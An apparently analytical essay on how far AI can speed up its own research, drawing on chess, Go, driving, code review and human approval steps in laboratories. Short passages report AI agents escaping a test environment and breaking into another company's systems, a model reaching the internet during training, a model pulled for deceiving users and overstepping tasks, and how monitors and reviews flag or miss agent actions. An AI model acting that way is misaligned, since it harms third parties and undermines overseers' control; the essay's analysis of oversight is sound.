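The last 1% is harder to automate in a day. While humans still do 1% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 100 times, so a day produces at most about three months of ordinary progress. At Tadepalli's central estimate, cutting the human share tenfold through better software alone takes 720 days at the ordinary pace, or about a week at 100 times that pace if everything speeds up, including training runs. Finishing in a day is therefore plausible only if existing models can already do the last tasks with better instructions or supporting software, so that the laboratory doesn't have to train a new model.

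## How long people stayed useful beside machines in chess, Go and driving

No laboratory has fully automated its research yet, so the evidence on what happens after machines overtake people comes from other fields. Chess, Go and driving have some of the best records, but people who cite them often mix up three stages. The catch-up period is the time a machine takes to go from weak to as good as the best people. The *complementarity period* comes next and lasts as long as a person and a machine together beat the machine alone. Removal is when people stop doing the work, which can be much later.

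| | Catch-up period | Complementarity period | Removal of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 20 years (1977–1997) | 2 to 28 years, depending on the dates chosen | Hasn't happened |
| Go | About 4 years (2013–2017) | Probably under 2 years in ordinary games | Hasn't happened |
| Driving | About 16 years (2007–2023), against average drivers | Still going on | Began in 2020 in one area, with remote staff still helping |

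The Amdahl ceiling on research disappears only when people stop doing the work. A forecast that assumes this happens as soon as AI matches the best researchers will therefore be too early, unless the other two intervals are very short.

### Chess: from club level to champion

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when computers overtook people. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins reports Kasparov's estimate that in 1977 computers already played better than all but the top 5% of people. They were still no match for the best players. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls playing 32 computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. He narrowly beat Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997.

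Chess computers took much longer to reach the level of the best players than they then spent closely matched with them. Kasparov thinks matches between people and computers were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines went quickly from too weak to too strong. He lost to Deep Blue in 1997 but tied matches in 2003 against two programs that ran on commercially available computers, so the complementarity period could reasonably start in 1997 or in the mid-2000s.

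Kasparov noticed that computers were better than people at calculation but worse at strategy. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each used a computer, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation. The result shows that a computer can narrow the gap between two people, but it doesn't show that a person adds anything to a computer, because no computer played alone.

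In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to qualify for the later rounds. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker computer "completely outclassed" the last machine playing without human help.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and that some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. They used three ordinary computers and four chess programs, and won the final 2.5–1.5. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process.

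A four-game final is weak evidence that process matters more than talent. But the unaided machines were eliminated early, which supports the more basic claim that people still added something in 2005. Much of what they added was managing the programs rather than judging chess positions. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), explains that the person mostly decided which program to follow when several disagreed. People also saved computing time by ruling out moves that weren't worth examining.

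### When people stopped adding strength

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008, with 849 by computers alone from the same years. He judged the moves with a later program, Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

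The two measures disagree partly because a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice without being much worse, so the size of errors seems to reflect playing strength better. However, many of the best computer results came from a series of matches that gave each program two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The computers' longer thinking time may have hidden a contribution from the humans on the freestyle teams.

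Tournament results don't give a single date when people stopped helping chess machines either. In 2007 a machine with 32 processors, playing on its own, came first in a freestyle qualifier with 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). That is the earliest plausible date, but the machine had far more computing power than an ordinary home computer, so its win doesn't show that people had stopped helping on equal hardware.

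By November 2013, Cowen thought the change was close, as he argued in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). According to Business Insider's summary of his argument, *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* (2013), a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game in 2008, but this was increasingly not the case.

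Results from the next few years were mixed. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Intagrand, a team of people using computers, finished first of 30 entrants, with 20.5 points from 29 games. Entrants could let a program play alone in any round. Later that year Hikaru Nakamura, the top American player, lost 1–3 to Stockfish, according to Chess.com's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014). He had help from Rybka, an older program, for part of the match and a one-pawn advantage for the rest. The match shows that a great player couldn't make up for a weaker program, but it didn't test whether he could have improved Stockfish's play. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, a program playing alone came first, and the best team with a person in it came third.

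Then Google DeepMind developed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen answered yes, for now. He thought people might become useful again once there were several programs as strong as AlphaZero, because the programs would sometimes disagree and a person could look into the disagreements. By 2024, strong programs with very different designs did disagree, and choosing between them mattered again, but a program made the choice.

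### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

People seem to have stayed useful longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any computer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, suggests with low confidence that people help by choosing which opening lines the computer analyses. There are far too many lines for a computer to search them all deeply.

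In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence world championship, writes that people could still find strong moves that programs missed until programs based on neural networks took over in the previous two years. In one game, programs of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to an ending that the defender could always hold. Edwards had studied the position and found a different move, which won. In another game, which began in 2017, he found a strong move that people and programs had overlooked because a shallow search suggests that it loses a piece.

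It is hard to say how much of this was due to the person. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, attributes his win in the second game partly to Russian players' lack of powerful computers under international sanctions. He also thinks this shortage is the main reason the Russian team finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad. If weaker hardware can put a team of excellent players near the bottom, results must depend mostly on the machines.

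Championship games had become very hard to win. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the 120 games in the 32nd final produced one ordinary win, not counting a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game and failed. In one draw, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50.

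*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the next final. All ten wins occurred because a former champion died during the event. Ten players shared the title.

The draws in these events show that any remaining human contribution hardly ever changes who wins, but they don't show that people now add nothing. If perfect chess ends in a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect sides will draw whether or not a person improved one of them. A comparison with programs playing alone on the same hardware would show whether people still help, but these events don't include such programs.

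| Proposed end of the complementarity period | Evidence | Years since 1997 | Years since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A machine alone wins a freestyle qualifier | 10 | 2 |
| 2013 | Cowen sees the turning point approaching | 16 | 8 |
| 2017 | A program alone wins a freestyle tournament | 20 | 12 |
| 2018 | AlphaZero | 21 | 13 |
| About 2021 | Neural-network programs reach correspondence chess | 24 | 16 |
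| 2025 | A correspondence final ends without an ordinary win | 28 | 20 |

In chess games played in an afternoon, people most likely stopped adding anything useful to a computer's play between 2013 and 2017, roughly ten years after computers became clearly stronger than every person. In games that gave them days to think, people probably stayed useful for several years longer.

People's contribution to chess also changed. In 1998 Kasparov provided the strategy, and in 2005 two amateurs provided a good way of managing several programs. By 2017 Edwards was contributing opening research, and by 2020 very long plans in positions where little could change. So even in a single game with fixed rules, people's role shrank in stages as programs improved, and the later stages involved directing the machines more than playing chess. Similarly, researchers now spend their time choosing experiments for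 AI to run.

None of this removed people from chess. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, points out that more people play than ever before and that the human world championship draws larger audiences. Spectators want to watch people, so a stronger machine isn't a substitute. The evidence from correspondence chess, where computers now do most of the work, is more mixed. Tani found only 15 of the 17 qualified players he needed for the 34th final, but entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players earn titles, rose by 6% in 2024. An AI laboratory wants better models and has no spectators, so it would need some other reason to keep people.

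### Go: a much shorter overlap

In 2013 the best Go programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a strong professional. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. An improved version won 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's highest-rated player, 3–0. Go programs therefore took about four years to catch up with the best humans, compared with about twenty in chess.

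AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Within about a year and a half of the Lee match, Go programs no longer needed human games even for training.

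People stayed useful beside Go programs only briefly, partly because those programs didn't share the strategic weakness of earlier chess computers. Chess computers of the 1990s calculated far better than people but understood strategy worse, so each side could cover the other's weakness. AlphaGo's neural networks were strong at judging whole positions, where people had been ahead. AlphaGo also passed the best players so quickly that people had little chance to add anything before the gap became very large.

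Go seems never to have had a tournament series like chess's freestyle events, so there is little direct evidence on how long a person could improve a program's play. In a 2017 exhibition, two professionals each partnered with AlphaGo, but neither pair played against AlphaGo alone. The estimate of "under two years" is an inference from the size of the gap.

Go professionals kept playing after AlphaGo appeared, and their play improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades before AlphaGo and rose markedly afterwards. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and those moves became better. Learning of this kind can prolong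 people's usefulness, but it still left Go professionals far weaker than the programs.

Superhuman programs still had serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. It won by steering the game into an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo consistently misjudged. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

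In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the weakness, including training the AI on the attacks. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

So people may have stopped improving Go programs' play in ordinary games within two years, while remaining useful as a check on rare failures. A person who knew the pattern could have warned KataGo and turned some losses into wins. But it took a program to find the flaw, and another program might learn to watch for it. Seven years after AlphaGo, a Go program's average strength was still a poor guide to how badly it could fail in unfamiliar positions. Similarly, an AI system doing research might usually choose good experiments but consistently misread one kind of result.

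### Driving: the person moves out of the car

In November 2007 the American defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a closed air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles over a course of about 60 miles. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and a car from Carnegie Mellon University won. Many people thought driverless taxis were only a few years away.

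Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 13 years after the DARPA race. In 2023 Waymo's own researchers reported that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with injuries per mile than human drivers, based on about 7 million miles. They compared the cars with the average driver, not the best one. On this evidence, driverless cars took roughly 16 years after the race to catch up with human drivers, and only in a few cities and mostly in good weather.

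People then left the driver's seat, but some still help remotely. When a Waymo car meets an unclear situation, such as a blocked road, it can request help from a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route while the car keeps control. A car with this occasional help still does better than one without it, so driving's complementarity period has not clearly ended.

How often people help driverless cars depends on the company and on what counts as help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, employed about 1.5 support staff for each car, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said its cars got remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every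 43 cars.

Waymo's figure is a staffing level, so it doesn't show how many requests each worker handles. It also leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars. As a rough estimate, remote assistance takes about 2 hours of work for every 100 hours that a car is in the fleet, and somewhat more for every 100 hours of driving, because some cars are always parked. If the same were true of a laboratory, people would still be doing at least 2% of the original work, and the Amdahl ceiling on the speedup would be at most 50-fold.

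Even when people do only a small share of the work on average, they can delay the whole system if many requests reach them at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived together that workers responded late, and cars stood still in traffic. A laboratory could have the same problem if thousands of agents all needed a human decision on the same afternoon.

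Driving took so long to automate partly because mistakes in rare situations can cause crashes. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly would crash within days. Mistakes in small experiments do much less harm, so driving probably overstates how long people will be needed for that work. It is a better guide to decisions such as starting a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, where a laboratory can't afford many failures.

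### Experiments on people working with AI

Evidence from chess comes mostly from enthusiasts who were very good at working with computers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of people and tasks. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better than people working alone, so AI usually helped the person, but the person often made the AI's results worse.

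Combining people and AI tended to bring a gain when people were better to begin with and a loss when AI was better, a difference the average doesn't show. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it override its correct answers.

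The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and machines showed performance losses on tasks where people chose between given options, and did significantly better on tasks where people created something, such as text or images. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so this difference is less certain. Research includes both kinds of work, since researchers choose which proposed experiments to run and also invent new ones, which is closer to creation.

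These findings suggest that the complementarity period can be very short, or not happen at all, when people have no special skill in working with the machine. If the AI is better than the person, and the two together do worse than the AI alone, the person is already a hindrance. But the experiments mostly lasted minutes or hours and often used people without much training. Researchers who work with the same AI systems every day will probably learn when to overrule them, as the freestyle players did.

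Expertise isn't always enough to make a person useful beside a machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference materials scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. This trial is newer than the experiments in the meta-analysis, which were published up to June 2023. The doctors were experts in medicine but had little practice with the model. The trial also tested only part of a doctor's job, because written cases leave out examining a patient.

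### How far the comparison with research holds

A game of chess or Go has one objective, and the result is known within hours. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples because it could always determine from the rules which moves were legal and who had won. Some research tasks, such as the tuning that Andrej Karpathy's agent did overnight, come fairly close to this. But nobody can simulate a year of a laboratory's work millions of times to find out which research direction was best.

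Research also consists of many tasks, so a game can at most model how one of them is automated. Suppose a laboratory has five tasks left to automate, and people remain useful on each for ten years after AI matches the best of them. If AI reaches that level on one task every two years, the last person stops being useful 18 years after AI catches up on the first task. If AI reaches it on all five within a year, the process takes at most 11 years. If people remain useful on each task for only one year, as might be the case in Go, the totals fall to nine years and at most two. The histories of games can suggest how long people stay useful on each task, but not how far apart in time AI catches up on different tasks, and the total depends on both.

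People may stay useful beside machines for less time in AI research than the ten years or so they did in chess. After the 1997 match, IBM closed the Deep Blue project, and other computer chess projects lost their sponsors, as Kasparov recalls. Small teams and hobbyists then did much of the work, until a well-funded laboratory with a new method quickly surpassed them with AlphaZero. By contrast, AI laboratories are now putting enormous resources into automating their own research.

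Speed should also shorten the overlap. In chess, people stopped helping sooner in 90-minute games than in games where they had days for each move, because the machine could be calculating during the time a person spends thinking. Suppose an AI system takes 40 hours to complete a round of research, and a person then reviews the result for an hour before the next round starts. The review is worthwhile if it makes each round more than 2.5% more valuable. If the system later takes only one hour per round, the same review doubles the time and has to double the value. A person's reviews can therefore begin to slow progress overall even if the person is as good at reviewing as before. The effect is smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power anyway, since people can review earlier results in the meantime.

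Slow feedback makes it hard to know when people have stopped helping. Chess has exact results, thousands of recorded games and programs that can grade every move, yet experts still disagree by more than a decade about when people stopped improving on the programs' play. A laboratory would make only a few dozen large decisions a year and might wait months to learn how each turned out. It could keep people long after they had stopped helping, or remove them while they were still catching errors that nobody else would notice. People may also stay because a rule requires them and not because they help, as happens in parts of medicine and once happened with lift operators.

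## Human approval kept by policy, trust or law

A sign-off step, which people keep even where AI could do it, limits the pace of research whether or not the person improves anything.

### How an approval limits a research cycle

Suppose one round of research takes 30 days. The work takes 28 of them, and for the other two the next round waits while somebody approves the result. If AI does the work s times as fast and the approval takes as long as before, then

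speedup = 30 / (2 + 28/s)

| AI does the work faster by | Length of a round | Speedup | Approval's share of the round | Speedup without the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 30 days | 1 | 7% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.8 days | 6.3 | 42% | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 13 | 88% | 107 |
| No limit | 2 days | 15 | 100% | No limit |

The approver may spend only an hour reading, while the request waits in a queue for the rest of the two days. If the round used to take 200 hours of human work, that hour is 0.5% of it, and a calculation based on working hours would give a ceiling of 200. The limit of 15 comes from elapsed time, which the automated share doesn't measure because it counts working hours.

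Requiring human approval can also reduce the benefit of automating the last hard tasks. If people still did 1% of the round themselves, or 0.3 days, the maximum speedup would be 13 times. Automating that last 1% would raise it only to 15 times.

A laboratory can avoid waiting by running many projects in parallel, but then the number of reviewers becomes the limit. Delays become lengthy well before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and requests arriving at random, the average time to a decision is the length of a review divided by the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free. If a review takes half an hour, the average decision takes one hour when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, five hours at 90%, and 25 hours at 98%.

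People can check a random sample, or only the cases that an automatic system flags, instead of approving everything. The next table compares these options for a group of reviewers with 60 hours a day between them. An ordinary review takes half an hour and a flagged case takes two hours. Any item that goes to a person waits two days.

| What people approve | Ceiling, one item per round | Ceiling, 100 items per round | Items a day the reviewers can handle |
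|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 15 | 15 | 120 |
| A random tenth | 150 | 15 | 1,200 |
| The 1% that a system flags | 1,500 | 24 | 3,000 |

Reviewing only sampled or flagged items lets reviewers handle far more work, but it shortens the wait much less if a round contains many items and can't finish until people have cleared all the selected ones. In a round of 100 items, a 10% sampling rate almost always selects at least one for review, and a 1% flagging rate stops 63% of rounds. A laboratory can remove this wait by letting work continue while people check it, but then it discovers some mistakes only after building on them.

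### Code review under pressure

Code review is the human approval step with the best data. A colleague traditionally reads and approves a change before it enters a company's shared code. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company ran it on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached users, so the tool evidently catches some mistakes that people miss. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, so this result doesn't show that it could replace people.

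He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged code changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it excludes company-wide shifts in the same months.

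| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Total code changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving more of them without comment. The number of changes that got a written comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on comments for the same 39% of changes as before, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, total output could have grown to only 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1 times. The company avoided this limit by weakening the approval step.

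Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code than to add features. The missing reviews may not have been catching many problems. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging, though they went through no more rounds of revision. Late in the study, the company started approving some changes automatically.

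This was an ordinary software business with unlimited AI tools, and an AI laboratory might be more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the closest evidence on AI research code, using public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" were already getting less review before coding agents existed, but their rate has dropped a lot since early 2024, from around 50% to below 30%.

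Some projects have chosen to slow the work down instead. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people, according to *the final bottleneck*, a programmer's essay from February 2026. The essay's other option is to give in and let machines review what machines write. Most developers fall between the two. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments for them to check, and only 13% to 23% let it comment without a person. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub already involves an agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

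### Fifty cases a week

Approving only flagged cases can reduce human work to almost nothing. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, usually within seconds. It examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those went to people.

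Business Today adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand. So there were roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people reviewed one in every one to two million. If each review took two hours, three full-time reviewers could handle them. Approving every decision by hand, at one minute each, would take about 94,000 people.

These figures concern safety monitoring, which looks for agents doing something dangerous or forbidden. Nobody uses the 50 cases to decide whether an experiment was worth running or its result is right. Anthropic's index showed that people still took part in every kind of research task. But the monitoring figures show that a laboratory can watch a very large number of agents without human attention limiting the pace. They don't show whether the automatic layers pass the right 50 cases to people.

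OpenAI also has people review flagged cases, with stricter rules on what happens while they decide. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Work therefore stops when people are too busy to investigate. If work could instead continue until someone objected, a shortage of reviewers would not slow research, but it would make the check useless just when many things were going wrong.

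Human review can start quickly. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Eighteen minutes is a tiny part of a 30-day round, but what followed took much longer.

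### Company rules and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after that breach, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It had already paused some work in August, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that earlier pause, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

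These pauses affected internal research. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to frontier research, with many projects waiting for more secure computing environments. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. Research didn't stop completely, because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs to test its safeguards.

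The two pauses add up to 25 days, or 7% of a year. If pauses always took 7% of the calendar, they would reduce progress by 7% at any speed, without limiting how fast research could go. But a laboratory may have more accidents as it does more research. If each amount of research that used to take a year brought one 11-day pause, research could never go more than 33 times as fast as before, because the pauses would then fill the whole year.

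Some delays of this kind don't affect research. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had tended to deceive users and to go beyond the tasks they set. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, this was separate from the training pause, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model. Researchers could continue their work while customers waited for a better model.

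In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a permanent approval step inside research. It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A *safety case* is a full, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptably low, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in engineering.

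*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several human steps in OpenAI's training safety procedure. One team writes the safety case, another member of staff writes a report looking for holes in it, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

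AI could draft both the safety case and the objections, but the leaders would still need time to read them. If they spent five days reviewing each run, and a run used to last 180 days, the review alone would limit a series of runs to 36 times the old pace. They can't easily review only a sample of the runs, because a laboratory starts few frontier runs and each one could do a lot of harm.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers those later stages. A model needs one safety review before it moves from the research environment to staff use, and another before release. The first review can also slow research, because staff use the newest internal models to build the next ones.

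An older OpenAI policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties the approvals to what a model can do. Models with "High" capability in a dangerous field need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. A rule that affects only products can therefore start to affect research as models improve. AI self-improvement is one of the fields the framework tracks.

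### Trust, liability and legal requirements

Pressure from customers and courts is strongest when a laboratory releases a model, because the models that outsiders have to trust or can sue over are mostly the ones they use. A failed internal experiment normally harms nobody outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in was an exception, because an internal test damaged another company. If more internal tests damage other companies, insurers and lawyers will have reasons to ask that a named person approve each risky test.

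The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act of 2024 hardly affects AI research. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them, override their results and stop them. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but these don't require a person to approve each stage of research.

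Under an audit requirement such as Illinois's, unlike an approval requirement, research can continue while auditors examine records of what a company has done. An audit can cover internal work as well as products, but it slows a research cycle only if the company has to wait for the result or stop after a bad one.

| Source of the human step | Effect on internal research | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
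| Code review | Delays changes that need approval | Delays product code too |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Hold up frontier reinforcement learning | Only through later models |
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Delay staff use of new models | Delay release |
| Training pauses of 2026 | Stopped some runs for days or weeks | Delayed later models |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | None directly | Stopped the release |
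| Human-oversight rule in the EU AI Act | Exempt before a system enters use | Applies to high-risk systems |
| Outside audits | Can examine research without delaying it | Can examine products without delaying them |

Company policy is the main thing keeping people in the research cycle by choice rather than necessity. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". A government could turn this position into law, but for now a company can change its policy whenever it likes.

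### Lift operators and radiologists

People can stay in a job long after a machine seems able to do it, as lift operators did. Lifts that passengers could work with push buttons existed by about 1900, but most large buildings kept operators for another half-century. Many passengers were afraid to ride without one, and manufacturers later tried to reassure them with emergency telephones, stop buttons and recorded voices.

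Fear caused some of the 50-year delay, but much of it came from limits on what automatic lifts could do. Early ones could answer only one call at a time, which worked in a small block of flats but not in a busy office tower. Systems that could coordinate several lifts under heavy traffic arrived around 1950, when Otis installed lifts without operators in a large office building in Dallas. Most operators had gone by the 1970s, so the delay after the machines could do the whole job was closer to 20 years.

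Cost and labour disputes helped to end the use of lift operators. In September 1945 a strike by operators and other building workers brought much of Manhattan's business to a halt, and owners saw how much they depended on these workers. The economist James Bessen later compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census with those of 2010. He found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. In other occupations machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest.

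Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, still sign nearly all reports a decade after Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. He predicted in 2016 that AI would read images better than radiologists within five years. By 2020 a Google system had outperformed radiologists in a study of breast-cancer screening. Yet American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

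Part of the reason is legal. American federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and hospitals would be held responsible for cancers that unsupervised software missed. But capability also matters. A program that reads one kind of scan well may do worse on scans from another hospital's machines, and radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. So not all of the ten years was a delay by choice.

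Human approval can be reduced without being removed, as a Swedish trial of breast screening shows. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In 2023, Lång and colleagues reported on a trial of more than 80,000 women in which software sorted the images by risk, and low-risk ones got one reader instead of two. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and they found at least as many cancers. Because a person still looked at every image, the same staff could read only about 1.8 times as many. Software has started to work without human approval only in easy cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European approval for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

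AI laboratories could probably drop approvals faster than hospitals or building owners did, because their staff work with the models every day, no patient has to agree, and a faster cycle brings an immediate advantage. Events can also change trust. With lifts, a strike made people look like the unreliable part. In 2026 the opposite happened at OpenAI, where the machines broke the rules and the company added more people and more checks.

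### Whether approvals thin out or return

As AI speeds up research, competition gives laboratories more reason to weaken approvals. In the example of the 30-day round, a company that drops its two-day approval becomes only 7% faster before AI arrives. When AI does the work 100 times as fast, dropping the approval makes the company eight times as fast as a rival that keeps it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

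Human review can weaken without anyone deciding to end it. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that people approved without comment stayed at about half, while comments became rarer and AI reviews more common. A person who approves a change in ten seconds is still formally in charge, but the approval hardly slows the work. Rules that require only a signature may therefore leave a human step that affects neither speed nor safety.

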